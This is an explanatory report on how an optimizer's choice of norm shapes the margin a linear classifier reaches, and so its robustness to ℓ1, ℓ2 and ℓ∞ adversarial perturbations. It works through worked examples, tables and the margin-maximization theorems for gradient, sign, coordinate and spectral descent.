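# How the choice of optimizer and its norm affects adversarial robustness

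## What do norms and margins have to do with adversarial attacks?

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph. Its adversarial robustness is the degree to which its labels stay the same under small, deliberate changes to the input. The labels depend on the classifier's weights, which are adjustable numbers set by an optimizer. The optimizer repeatedly changes the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on its training data. Large models can usually fit the same training data in many ways, some much easier to attack than others, and the optimizer affects which of these fits training reaches. Optimizers and robustness are linked by norms, which are rules for measuring the length of a vector. One norm measures the attacker's change to the input, another measures the weights, and for simple classifiers each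 norm determines the other.

Even a very small classifier can be fragile. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained logistic regression, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the images. They then shifted every pixel up or down by 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is full ink, choosing whichever direction pushed the classifier toward the wrong digit. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still easily read digits altered this much.

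### Threat models and adversarial training

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Work on optimizers mostly fixes the first two by assuming that the attacker will accept any wrong label and knows the model's weights. This report therefore uses "threat model" to mean only the changes an attacker may make to an input: all perturbations δ whose size is at most ε in a stated norm, called the attack norm. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models highly limited, since real attackers need not respect a norm. They still defend their use, because the definition is precise enough to test and because a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

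Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when the attacker picks the worst perturbation allowed by the threat model. Researchers usually can't compute that perturbation exactly for a neural network, so they run the best attack they have and report an upper bound on robust accuracy. For example, Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, built a stronger ℓ1 attack by accounting for the fact that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and showed that earlier work had overestimated robustness in that norm.

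The standard defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training input with a worst-case version of itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem over the weights θ, with L the loss on an input x with label y:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack and the outer minimization is the training. In practice the two alternate. With the weights fixed, the algorithm takes several small steps on the input to raise the loss, bringing the input back inside the allowed set after each step. Then the optimizer updates the weights on the perturbed input as if it were ordinary data. With ε = 0 this is ordinary training. The attack norm appears only in the inner problem, while the optimizer works on the outer one, so the optimizer's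 norm need not match the attack norm.

### What each norm allows on an image

Most of the literature on adversarial attacks uses three norms. The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares (ordinary Euclidean length), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values per image, each between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein give the usual limits on perturbation size for CIFAR-10 as 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞.

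These budgets allow different kinds of perturbation. Under the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can change every value by up to about 3% of its range. Changing all of them by that much gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96, well over both of the other budgets. The ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker switch twelve values from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. The ℓ2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change one value by 0.5, half its range, or every value in the image by roughly 2/255.

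Adversarial perturbations look different depending on the norm. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) describes ℓ∞ perturbations as resembling random noise of almost uniform strength, both on and off the object. Perturbations optimized in ℓ2 make larger changes to the pixels that matter more to the classification, so they are concentrated on the object, especially around its edges. ℓ1 attacks tend to change a few pixels a lot and leave most of the image unchanged.

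ℓ1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes in a few values, but the ℓ1 budget does not force them to. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran a strong ℓ1 attack with a budget of 4 on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and fooled it on 96% of the images it had classified correctly. They then limited the change to any single value to 16/255, so that using the full budget meant changing at least 64 values. The attack still succeeded on about 93%.

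### The dual norm and the distance to the boundary

For a linear classifier, the effect of every such attack has an exact formula. The classifier computes a score w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Many models also add a constant b to the score, but this changes nothing essential below. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with score zero. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so the attacker tries to make w·δ large while keeping δ small.

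The dual norm measures how far this can go. Given an attack norm ‖·‖, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗, is the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. It follows by scaling that

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖∗ ‖δ‖ for every δ.

Hölder's inequality identifies the dual of each ℓp norm as the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. In the ℓ∞ case, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ is at most the sum of |wᵢ||δᵢ|, which is at most ‖δ‖∞‖w‖₁ because no |δᵢ| exceeds ‖δ‖∞.

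An attacker can always reach the bound, and Croce and Hein list the perturbations that do it. In ℓ∞ the best choice moves every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by exactly ε‖w‖₁. In ℓ2 it points along w. In ℓ1 it puts the entire budget on the one input with the largest weight, for a shift of ε‖w‖∞. (To lower the score, the attacker reverses the signs.)

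The distance from x to the boundary now follows. A perturbation that reaches the boundary must satisfy w·(x + δ) = 0, hence |w·δ| = |w·x|. By the inequality, |w·x| ≤ ‖w‖∗ ‖δ‖, so δ has size at least |w·x| / ‖w‖∗. The worst-case perturbation, scaled to the right length, achieves this value. Therefore

distance from x to the boundary = |w·x| / ‖w‖∗,

with the distance measured in the attack norm and the weights in its dual. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, based a method for separating two sets of points on a closed form of this kind.

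A linear classifier with weights w = (3, 4) gives the input x = (2, 2) a score of 14. The weights have ℓ1 norm 7, ℓ2 norm 5 and ℓ∞ norm 4. An ℓ∞ attacker therefore needs a perturbation of size 14/7 = 2 to bring the score to zero, subtracting 2 from both inputs. An ℓ2 attacker needs 14/5 = 2.8. An ℓ1 attacker needs 14/4 = 3.5, all of it subtracted from the second input.

The three numbers are close together in two dimensions but can be far apart in thousands, which is central to the explanation Goodfellow and colleagues gave for adversarial examples. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. For example, suppose two classifiers on 3,072 inputs both have weights of ℓ2 norm 1 and give the same score at some point, but one has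 a single nonzero weight and the other has 3,072 equal weights. The point is the same ℓ2 distance from both boundaries. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it is about 55 times closer to the boundary of the classifier with equal weights, because that classifier's ℓ1 norm is √3,072 times larger. Under ℓ1 attacks, it is about 55 times farther from that boundary than from the other.

### Three problems with one solution

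Suppose each training input xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, so that yᵢ w·xᵢ is positive exactly when the classifier is right. The data are linearly separable if some w makes yᵢ w·xᵢ positive for every i. For such a w, the robust radius is the largest perturbation size that changes no prediction on the training points. By the distance formula, it equals the smallest yᵢ w·xᵢ divided by ‖w‖∗.

This is also the definition of a margin, with ‖·‖∗ as the parameter norm, the norm that measures the weights. Some authors name an "ℓ∞ margin" after the norm on the attack and others after the norm on the weights, so the same term can refer to two different quantities. The lecture notes *Support Vector Machines (SVM)* (Yu, 2024) also use the plain norm for the weights and the dual norm for the inputs, the reverse of the convention used here.

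Which linear classifier has the largest robust radius? Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski answered this in their 2009 book *Robust Optimization*, and Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, used the result to connect robustness with the choice of optimizer. On separable data, three problems are equivalent, in the sense that a solution of one readily gives a solution of the others:

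1. Maximally robust classifier: find the w that keeps every training point correctly classified under all perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, for the largest possible ε.
2. Maximum-margin classifier: among all w with ‖w‖∗ ≤ 1, find the one whose smallest yᵢ w·xᵢ is largest.
3. Minimum-norm classifier: among all w with yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every i, find the one with the smallest ‖w‖∗.

The proof starts from the worst allowed δ, since a classifier that withstands it withstands all the others. This δ lowers yᵢ w·xᵢ by exactly ε‖w‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm, so the first problem is to find the largest ε with yᵢ w·xᵢ > ε‖w‖∗ at every point. Multiplying w by a positive constant changes no prediction, so we can fix ‖w‖∗ = 1, which gives the second problem. Alternatively, we can scale w until its smallest yᵢ w·xᵢ equals 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖∗, so maximizing it means minimizing ‖w‖∗.

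We can see how much the solution to the minimum-norm problem depends on the norm by solving it in each of the three parameter norms for a single data point, x = (2, 1) with label +1.

| Parameter norm minimized | Weights | Robust radius, ℓ∞ attacks | Robust radius, ℓ2 attacks | Robust radius, ℓ1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (1/2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| ℓ2 | (2/5, 1/5) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
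| ℓ∞ | (1/3, 1/3) | 1.50 | 2.12 | 3.00 |

Each classifier is the most robust linear classifier against attacks measured in the dual of the norm it minimizes, but it is less robust than the best linear classifier against attacks measured in other norms.

The equivalence gives no guarantee for test inputs that lie far from the training points. The minimum-norm problem does have a practical advantage over adversarial training because it contains no ε, which adversarial training needs in advance. For linear logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks, the inner maximization has a closed form, and the loss on one point becomes ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)). Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this resembles an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, except that the norm sits inside the loss, so its influence can fade once the classifier is confident enough. If ε is smaller than the largest achievable radius, many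 classifiers withstand the attack, and training does not necessarily find the most robust one. If ε is far too large, as Faghri and colleagues point out, the best solution is to always predict the most frequent label.

### Why the training loss leaves the choice open

Ordinary training solves none of these three problems explicitly. It only lowers the loss, and on separable data this does little to narrow the choice of classifier. Yu observes that if w separates the data, so does every vector close enough to w, so there are infinitely many separating classifiers. Models with more weights than data points have even more freedom. Fitting n labels exactly means solving n equations, w·xᵢ = yᵢ, in d unknown weights. When d exceeds n and the data points are linearly independent, these equations have a solution for any labels, and the solutions form a family with d − n free dimensions.

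The usual losses do not single out a member of this family. The logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)), never reaches zero, but scaling up any separating w brings it arbitrarily close to zero on every training point. In the one-point example, the three classifiers in the table all give the training point a score of 1, so they have the same loss, about 0.31, but their robust radii against ℓ1 attacks range from 2 to 3.

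Something other than the loss value must therefore determine which classifier training produces. This is called implicit bias, which Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, define by asking which solutions an optimization algorithm selects among those compatible with minimizing the training objective. An explicit penalty on the weights could also determine the classifier, but implicit bias operates even without one. The optimizer is one source of implicit bias, and Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, also name the loss function and the architecture.

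If an optimizer tends to find separating classifiers with a small norm of some kind, the equivalence implies that those classifiers best resist perturbations measured in the dual of that norm. Mathematicians have worked out which norm training keeps small for steepest descent, a family of optimizers with one member for each norm.

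## How does an optimizer choose among classifiers that fit the data equally well?

Steepest descent starts from a linear approximation. Near the current weights w, a small change v alters the training loss by about g·v, where g is the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. The best change makes g·v as negative as possible. Doubling v doubles the improvement, so a comparison makes sense only between changes of equal length, and the result depends on which norm measures the length. Steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ therefore solves

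minimize g·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1

and adds the solution, multiplied by a step size, to the weights. An attacker on a linear classifier solves the same problem, with the classifier's weights in place of g. The smallest possible value of g·v is therefore −‖g‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is again the dual norm.

A method is normalized if every step has the same length in the chosen norm. The unnormalized version multiplies the best direction by ‖g‖∗, the dual norm of the gradient, so its steps shrink as the loss flattens out. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) defines the unnormalized step as the v that minimizes g·v + ½‖v‖². This is equivalent, because a step of length c in the best direction gives −c‖g‖∗ + c²/2, which is smallest at c = ‖g‖∗. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) classifies ordinary gradient descent as unnormalized and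 sign descent with a fixed step as normalized.

### The steps in four norms

For the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, the steps have the same form as the worst-case attacks in the previous section. In ℓ2 the step points opposite the gradient, and its unnormalized version is −g, the usual gradient descent step. In ℓ∞ every weight moves by the same amount, in the direction opposite the sign of its slope, which is sign descent. In ℓ1 only the weight with the steepest slope moves, which is coordinate descent.

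Some weights form a matrix, as in a linear classifier with several classes. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. To find the steepest step in this norm, write the gradient matrix as G = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, in which U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers called singular values. Each singular value can contribute at most its own size to the inner product of G with a matrix of spectral norm 1, and UVᵀ achieves all of these contributions at once. The normalized step is therefore −UVᵀ, the form that Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, give for spectral descent. It sets every singular value to 1, much as sign descent sets the size of every entry to 1. (Muon is a practical relative of this method.)

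| Norm of the step | Method | Normalized step | Length of the unnormalized step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Gradient descent | −g/‖g‖₂ | ‖g‖₂ |
| ℓ∞ | Sign descent | −sign(g) | ‖g‖₁ |
| ℓ1 | Coordinate descent | −sign(gᵢ) on the weight with the largest slope, 0 elsewhere | ‖g‖∞ |
| Spectral | Spectral descent | −UVᵀ | Sum of the singular values of G |

These steps can select different classifiers even when there is only one training point. Suppose that point is x = (2, 1) with label +1, the loss is exp(−w·x) and training starts from w = (0, 0). The gradient is always a negative multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent moves along (2, 1), sign descent along (1, 1) and coordinate descent along (1, 0). All three drive the loss to zero, and their directions are those of the minimum-norm classifiers in the previous section's table.

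### The margin theorem

With more than one training point, the gradient changes direction during training and the answer is no longer obvious. Daniel Soudry and colleagues had shown in 2017 that gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier. Gunasekar and colleagues proved the corresponding result for every norm. Their theorem concerns linearly separable data and the exponential loss

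L(w) = sum over i of exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ).

From any starting weights, unnormalized steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ satisfies

minᵢ yᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖ → γ,

where γ is the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves. The parameter norm in the margin is the norm that defines the steps. If only one direction achieves γ, the weights converge to that direction. Their length grows without limit, which does not affect the predictions.

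The theorem also limits the step size, which must stay below both a fixed number and 1/(B²L(w)), where B is the largest dual norm of any training input. (As printed, the theorem requires only a step size below the larger of the two bounds, but the proof uses both.) The second bound prevents a step from overshooting and raising the loss. It loosens as the loss L(w) falls, so only the fixed bound matters late in training.

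Work on boosting showed the need for a fixed bound on step size relative to the gradient. AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm, combines many simple classifiers by a weighted vote and adjusts one weight at a time, which makes it coordinate descent on the exponential loss. It often produces large ℓ1 margins, but in 2004 Cynthia Rudin, Ingrid Daubechies and Robert Schapire constructed a dataset on which it never reaches the maximum margin. Each AdaBoost step lowers the loss as far as possible along the chosen coordinate, and the size of these steps relative to the shrinking gradient can grow without limit.

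Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, showed that multiplying the steps by a constant ν below 1 largely repairs this. For m training points, the exponential loss and one standard choice of step, the ℓ1 margin after t steps is at least

γ(1 − ν/2) − ln(m)/(tνγ).

A smaller ν brings the eventual guarantee closer to γ, but the guarantee takes longer to reach. Telgarsky also tested a problem from the 2004 work, with eight data points and eight simple classifiers. Half-length steps reached the maximum margin but full steps did not, and the threshold was a ν of roughly 0.92. Gunasekar and colleagues followed Telgarsky's proof strategy and extended its central inequality from the ℓ1 norm to all norms.

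### Why the margin reaches its maximum

The argument is shortest when the steps are infinitely small, so that the weights move continuously. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich et al., 2024) calls this steepest flow. The weights move at speed ‖g‖∗ and the loss falls at rate ‖g‖∗², so the loss falls by ‖g‖∗ per unit of distance travelled. Let s be the total distance, measured in the parameter norm.

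The dual norm of the gradient cannot be small while the loss is large. To see this, take a classifier u with ‖u‖ = 1 and margin γ. The negative gradient is the sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, each multiplied by its own loss exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ). Since yᵢ u·xᵢ is at least γ for every i, the inner product of u with the negative gradient is at least γL(w). By the definition of the dual norm, this inner product is also at most ‖g‖∗. Therefore

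‖g‖∗ ≥ γL(w) for every w.

Now consider −ln L, which rises as the loss falls. Per unit of distance it rises by ‖g‖∗/L, which we have just shown to be at least γ. After a distance s,

−ln L(w) ≥ γs − ln L(w₀),

where w₀ is the starting point. No single point's loss exceeds the total, so the smallest score yᵢ w·xᵢ is at least −ln L(w). Meanwhile the triangle inequality keeps ‖w‖ below ‖w₀‖ + s, because the weights cannot end up farther from the start than they have travelled. Combining the two bounds gives, once γs exceeds ln L(w₀),

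margin ≥ (γs − ln L(w₀)) / (s + ‖w₀‖).

As s grows, the right-hand side tends to γ, the largest margin any classifier can have. The loss falls at the rate ‖g‖∗², which is at least γ²L², so the loss tends to zero. The exponential loss can approach zero only if all scores go to infinity. The weights must therefore move infinitely far, so s grows without limit.

The proof works because the parameter norm measures how much the weights grow, and its dual norm measures how fast the loss falls along the chosen step. If we measured the margin in another norm, these two quantities would no longer match.

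Because real steps have finite length, the curvature of the loss reduces the gain in −ln L. Gunasekar and colleagues bound this reduction by a²B²/2 for a step of length a. For unnormalized steps under a fixed bound on the step size, the reductions have a finite sum, which becomes negligible as ‖w‖ grows.

### The role of the loss function

The exponential loss is convenient because its slope is as large as the loss itself, but Gunasekar and colleagues note that the result extends to other losses with the same kind of tail, including the logistic loss. Fan and colleagues proved a version for normalized steps and cross-entropy, the standard loss for more than two classes. For classifiers whose weights form a matrix, gradient descent then maximizes the margin in the Frobenius norm, which is the ℓ2 norm of all the entries, while spectral descent maximizes it in the spectral norm. *From Spectral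 to Frobenius* (2026) starts from this contrast.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that gradient descent can miss the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier if the loss decays only polynomially. The points closest to the boundary eventually dominate the gradient when the loss has an exponential tail, but more distant points keep contributing when the tail is polynomial.

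The rule fails more broadly for the squared loss, because training ends at a finite point that can still depend on the early steps. Gradient descent still converges to the solution closest to the starting weights in the ℓ2 norm, but steepest descent in other norms has no such guarantee. Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm on two training points with three weights. The solution depended on the step size, and even with infinitely small steps it was not the one with the smallest ℓ4/3 norm.

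### How fast the margin approaches its limit

If the weights start at zero and there are n training points, the initial loss is n and the bound from the proof becomes

margin ≥ γ − ln(n)/s.

The shortfall is thus inversely proportional to the distance travelled, so it shrinks faster when the weights move faster. Under normalized flow, distance is proportional to time, so the shortfall shrinks like 1/t. Under unnormalized flow, the weights move at speed ‖g‖∗, which is at most B times the loss, and the loss falls like 1/t. Adding up speeds proportional to 1/t gives a distance proportional to log t, so the bound on the shortfall shrinks only like 1/log t. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) proved that, for gradient descent with a constant step size, the direction of the weights converges at this slow rate, ln(n)/ln(t), and that no better bound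 holds in general.

The 1/t rate is harder to obtain with finite steps. If every step has length a, each adds a curvature term of a²B²/2, so the total grows in proportion to the distance. The simple argument then guarantees only a margin within aB²/2 of the maximum, a shortfall like the ν/2 term in Telgarsky's bound. If the steps instead shrink in proportion to 1/√t, the distance grows like √t and the sum of the curvature terms only like log t, so the shortfall is about log t/√t. Nacson and colleagues proved this rate for gradient descent and, in an appendix, for steepest descent in any norm.

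Ji and Telgarsky proved a 1/t rate for gradient descent without shrinking the steps in this way. They tracked how much each training point contributes to the gradient and showed that the mixture of data points weighted by these contributions approaches the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. The square of that norm is smooth, which allows longer steps. In boosting, the corresponding quantity is a squared ℓ∞ norm, which has kinks where two entries tie for the largest magnitude, so the same proof does not work.

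*Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) extended the 1/t rate to all strongly convex norms, whose squares curve upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. These include the ℓq norms with q above 1 and at most 2. The ℓ1, ℓ∞ and spectral norms are not strongly convex, because the sets of vectors or matrices with norm 1 have flat faces. The guarantees for sign, coordinate and spectral descent therefore remain at about 1/√t.

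| Method | Loss | Shortfall in margin after t steps | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, fixed step size | Exponential or logistic | 1/log t | Soudry and colleagues |
| Steepest descent in any norm, normalized by the loss, shrinking steps | Exponential | log t/√t | Nacson and colleagues |
| Normalized sign or spectral descent, shrinking steps | Cross-entropy | About 1/√t | Fan and colleagues |
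| Gradient descent, step size growing as the loss falls | Exponential or logistic | 1/t | Ji and Telgarsky |
| Steepest descent in a strongly convex norm, same kind of step size | Exponential | 1/t | Wang and colleagues |
| The same in an ℓq norm (1 < q ≤ 2), with momentum and an extra gradient | Exponential | 1/t² | Wang and colleagues |

### Why a finite run may stop far from the limit

These rates imply very different training times. Halving the shortfall takes twice as many steps at a rate of 1/t and four times as many at 1/√t. At 1/log t, the number of steps must be squared, so halving the shortfall left after a thousand steps takes a million steps in total, and halving it again takes a trillion.

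The training loss is a poor guide to whether the decision boundary has settled. Nacson and colleagues point out that under plain gradient descent the loss falls like 1/t, while the margin approaches its maximum at a rate of only 1/log t, so the boundary keeps moving long after the classifier has labelled every training point correctly. The weights at step t equal ŵ log t plus a bounded remainder, where ŵ is the minimum-ℓ2-norm classifier. The remainder includes the influence of the starting weights, whose effect on the direction of the weights fades only as log t grows.

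The one-point example shows how slow this can be. Start from w = (−1, 2) instead of zero, so that x = (2, 1) has a score of exactly 0. Under gradient flow the weights at time t are

w = (−1, 2) + (ln(1 + 5t)/5) · (2, 1).

Under unnormalized flow, the loss is about 0.0000002 at t = 1,000,000, but the weights, roughly (5.2, 5.1), are still 18 degrees away from the ℓ2 solution. They point almost exactly along (1, 1), the ℓ∞ solution that sign descent approaches. Normalized flow gets within 1.3 degrees of the ℓ2 solution after traveling a distance of 100. Unnormalized flow would need a time of about 10⁹⁶ to travel that far.

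Nacson and colleagues trained logistic regression for 100,000 iterations on synthetic data with a known maximum-margin classifier. Normalized gradient descent approached this classifier much faster than plain gradient descent, measured by both angle and margin.

Training on small random batches adds a further condition, because each step follows the gradient of only part of the data. For steepest descent with momentum, *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) proves a margin rate if the maximum margin exceeds an error term set by the momentum and the batch size.

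### When several classifiers share the maximum margin

The maximum-margin classifier is unique up to scaling in the ℓ2 norm, but several classifiers can tie for the maximum margin in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. The theorem guarantees that the margin converges to γ, so the weights, rescaled to norm 1, come arbitrarily close to the set of maximum-margin classifiers. It does not determine which member of the set they approach, or whether they converge to a single one. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) therefore analyzes the distance to the whole set of ℓ∞ maximum-margin classifiers, using an inequality that Alan Hoffman published in 1952.

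Coordinate descent has no unique step when two slopes tie for the largest, and neither does sign descent when a weight's slope is zero. The results of Gunasekar and colleagues and of Fan and colleagues hold whichever step the optimizer takes, but the final classifier can depend on that choice.

Suppose the only training point is x = (1, 1) with label +1. The loss then always has the same slope in both weights, so coordinate descent can update either one. If it starts from zero and always picks the first weight, it ends up in the direction (1, 0). If it alternates between the two, it approaches the direction (1/2, 1/2). Scaled to an ℓ1 norm of 1, both classifiers give the point a score of 1, so they have the same margin and the same robust radius of 1 against ℓ∞ attacks. The first classifier also has a radius of 1 against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, while the second has a radius of 1.41 against ℓ2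 attacks and 2 against ℓ1 attacks.

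## Which optimizer protects against which kind of perturbation?

Each steepest descent method favours classifiers whose weights are small in one norm, and such classifiers resist perturbations measured in the dual of that norm. From these two facts, Faghri and colleagues derived a corollary for linearly separable data. Under the margin theorem's conditions on the loss and step size, steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ approaches the largest robust radius that any linear classifier can have against attacks measured in the dual norm ‖·‖∗. For the three common attack norms, this gives the following pairs.

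| Optimizer | Parameter norm it keeps small | Attack norm it resists best |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Sign descent | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |

The way each method distributes the weights explains these pairs. Coordinate descent tends to put all the weight on a few inputs, so most of an ℓ∞ attacker's many small changes have no effect. Sign descent tends to give many inputs weights of similar size, so an ℓ1 attacker has no heavily weighted input to target.

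The same rule covers the norms in between. Steepest descent in the ℓq norm, with q = p/(p − 1), protects against ℓp attacks, so the matching norm for ℓ3 attacks is ℓ1.5. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Robust ML* (Frank, Srebro and colleagues) gives the same rule for adversarial training.

Spectral descent follows the rule when the input is a matrix, such as a greyscale image, and there are two classes. It then best resists perturbations measured by the sum of their singular values, which is the dual of the spectral norm. With several classes and vector inputs, the weights form a matrix but the perturbation is a vector, so the two norms are not duals. A perturbation δ then changes the difference between two class scores by at most √2 ‖δ‖₂ times the spectral norm of the weights. A large spectral margin therefore guarantees some ℓ2 robustness, but not the maximum.

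The corollary also leaves out the constant b that many linear models add to the score. Faghri and colleagues suggest adding an input that always equals 1, so that b becomes an ordinary weight, or subtracting the mean from the data before training. The first remedy slightly changes the problem, because the optimizer then keeps the combined norm of the weights and b small, as if the attacker could change the constant input too.

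### Why an "ℓ∞ margin" can mean robustness to ℓ1 attacks

Adam, one of the most popular optimizers in deep learning, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its steps resemble those of sign descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that an idealized version of Adam reaches the "maximum ℓ∞-margin" on linear problems. This margin is the score divided by ‖w‖∞, which is a distance in the ℓ1 norm. Adam's classifier is therefore the most robust one against ℓ1 attacks, and it may be a poor one against ℓ∞ attacks. The margin's name makes this easy to get backwards, especially since ℓ∞ attacks are a standard threat model for images.

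Other papers use the same name for the opposite quantity. Tsilivis and colleagues name margins after the attack norm, so they define the ℓ∞-margin by dividing by ‖w‖₁, and they maximize it with coordinate descent. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) follow the same convention in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. They therefore say that steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ maximizes the ‖·‖∗ margin, while Gunasekar and colleagues state the same theorem with the ‖·‖ margin.

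Research on boosting usually names the margin after the parameter norm. *AdaBoost and robust one-bit compressed sensing* (2021) describes AdaBoost with very small steps as maximizing the ℓ1-margin, which Tsilivis and colleagues call the ℓ∞-margin. Recent work on Adam, such as *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), also names the margin after the parameter norm.

In *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie also name the margin after the parameter norm. They note that, by Mangasarian's theorem, maximizing the ℓp margin maximizes the ℓq distance from the decision boundary to the closest training points, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For example, the ℓ1-margin classifier maximizes the ℓ∞ distance.

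The table shows what each definition implies for the two margins that readers are most likely to confuse.

| Smallest score divided by | Maximized by | Attacks resisted best | "ℓ1 margin" according to | "ℓ∞ margin" according to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₁ | Coordinate descent | ℓ∞ | Rosset and colleagues | Tsilivis and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| ‖w‖∞ | Sign descent | ℓ1 | Tsilivis and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |

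The safest way to identify the attack norm is to take the dual of the norm in the margin's denominator, whatever the margin is called. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is less ambiguous because it includes the perturbation's norm and size in the definition of robustness.

### One training point, three optimizers

Suppose the only training point is x = (3, 1) with label +1, and the weights start at zero. As in the earlier example with x = (2, 1), coordinate descent moves the weights along (1, 0), gradient descent along the training point, here (3, 1), and sign descent along (1, 1).

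The robust radius is the score divided by the norm of the weights, measured in the dual of the attack norm. Gradient descent's weights (3, 1) give x a score of 10. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and the weights have an ℓ1 norm of 4, so the radius against ℓ∞ attacks is 10/4 = 2.5. The other radii are calculated the same way.

| Optimizer | Direction | Robust radius, ℓ∞ attacks | Robust radius, ℓ2 attacks | Robust radius, ℓ1 attacks |
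|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | 2.5 | 3.16 | 3.33 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |

These radii can be compared within a column but not across columns, because a perturbation of size 3 means something different in each norm. An ℓ∞ attacker defeats sign descent's classifier by subtracting 2 from both inputs, which moves the point to (1, −1). Changing the second input has no effect on coordinate descent's classifier, so the attacker has to subtract 3 from the first. An ℓ1 attacker also needs a perturbation of size 3 to defeat coordinate descent's classifier, but needs one of size 4 for sign descent's, because each unit lowers the score by only 1 regardless of which input the attacker changes.

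The best radius in each column is the largest possible for a linear classifier without a constant term. Every such classifier gives the origin a score of zero, so an attacker can always reach the boundary by moving x to the origin. The radius therefore can't exceed the norm of x = (3, 1), which is 3 in ℓ∞, 3.16 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ1.

### How the gap grows with the number of inputs

If the training point has 100 inputs, the first equal to 3 and the other 99 equal to 1, coordinate descent still uses only the first input. Gradient descent gives it three times as much weight as each of the others, and sign descent weights all 100 equally.

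| Optimizer | Score, with weights as described | Robust radius, ℓ∞ attacks | Robust radius, ℓ2 attacks | Robust radius, ℓ1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent, weights (1, 0, …, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient descent, weights (3, 1, …, 1) | 108 | 1.06 | 10.39 | 36 |
| Sign descent, weights (1, 1, …, 1) | 102 | 1.02 | 10.2 | 102 |

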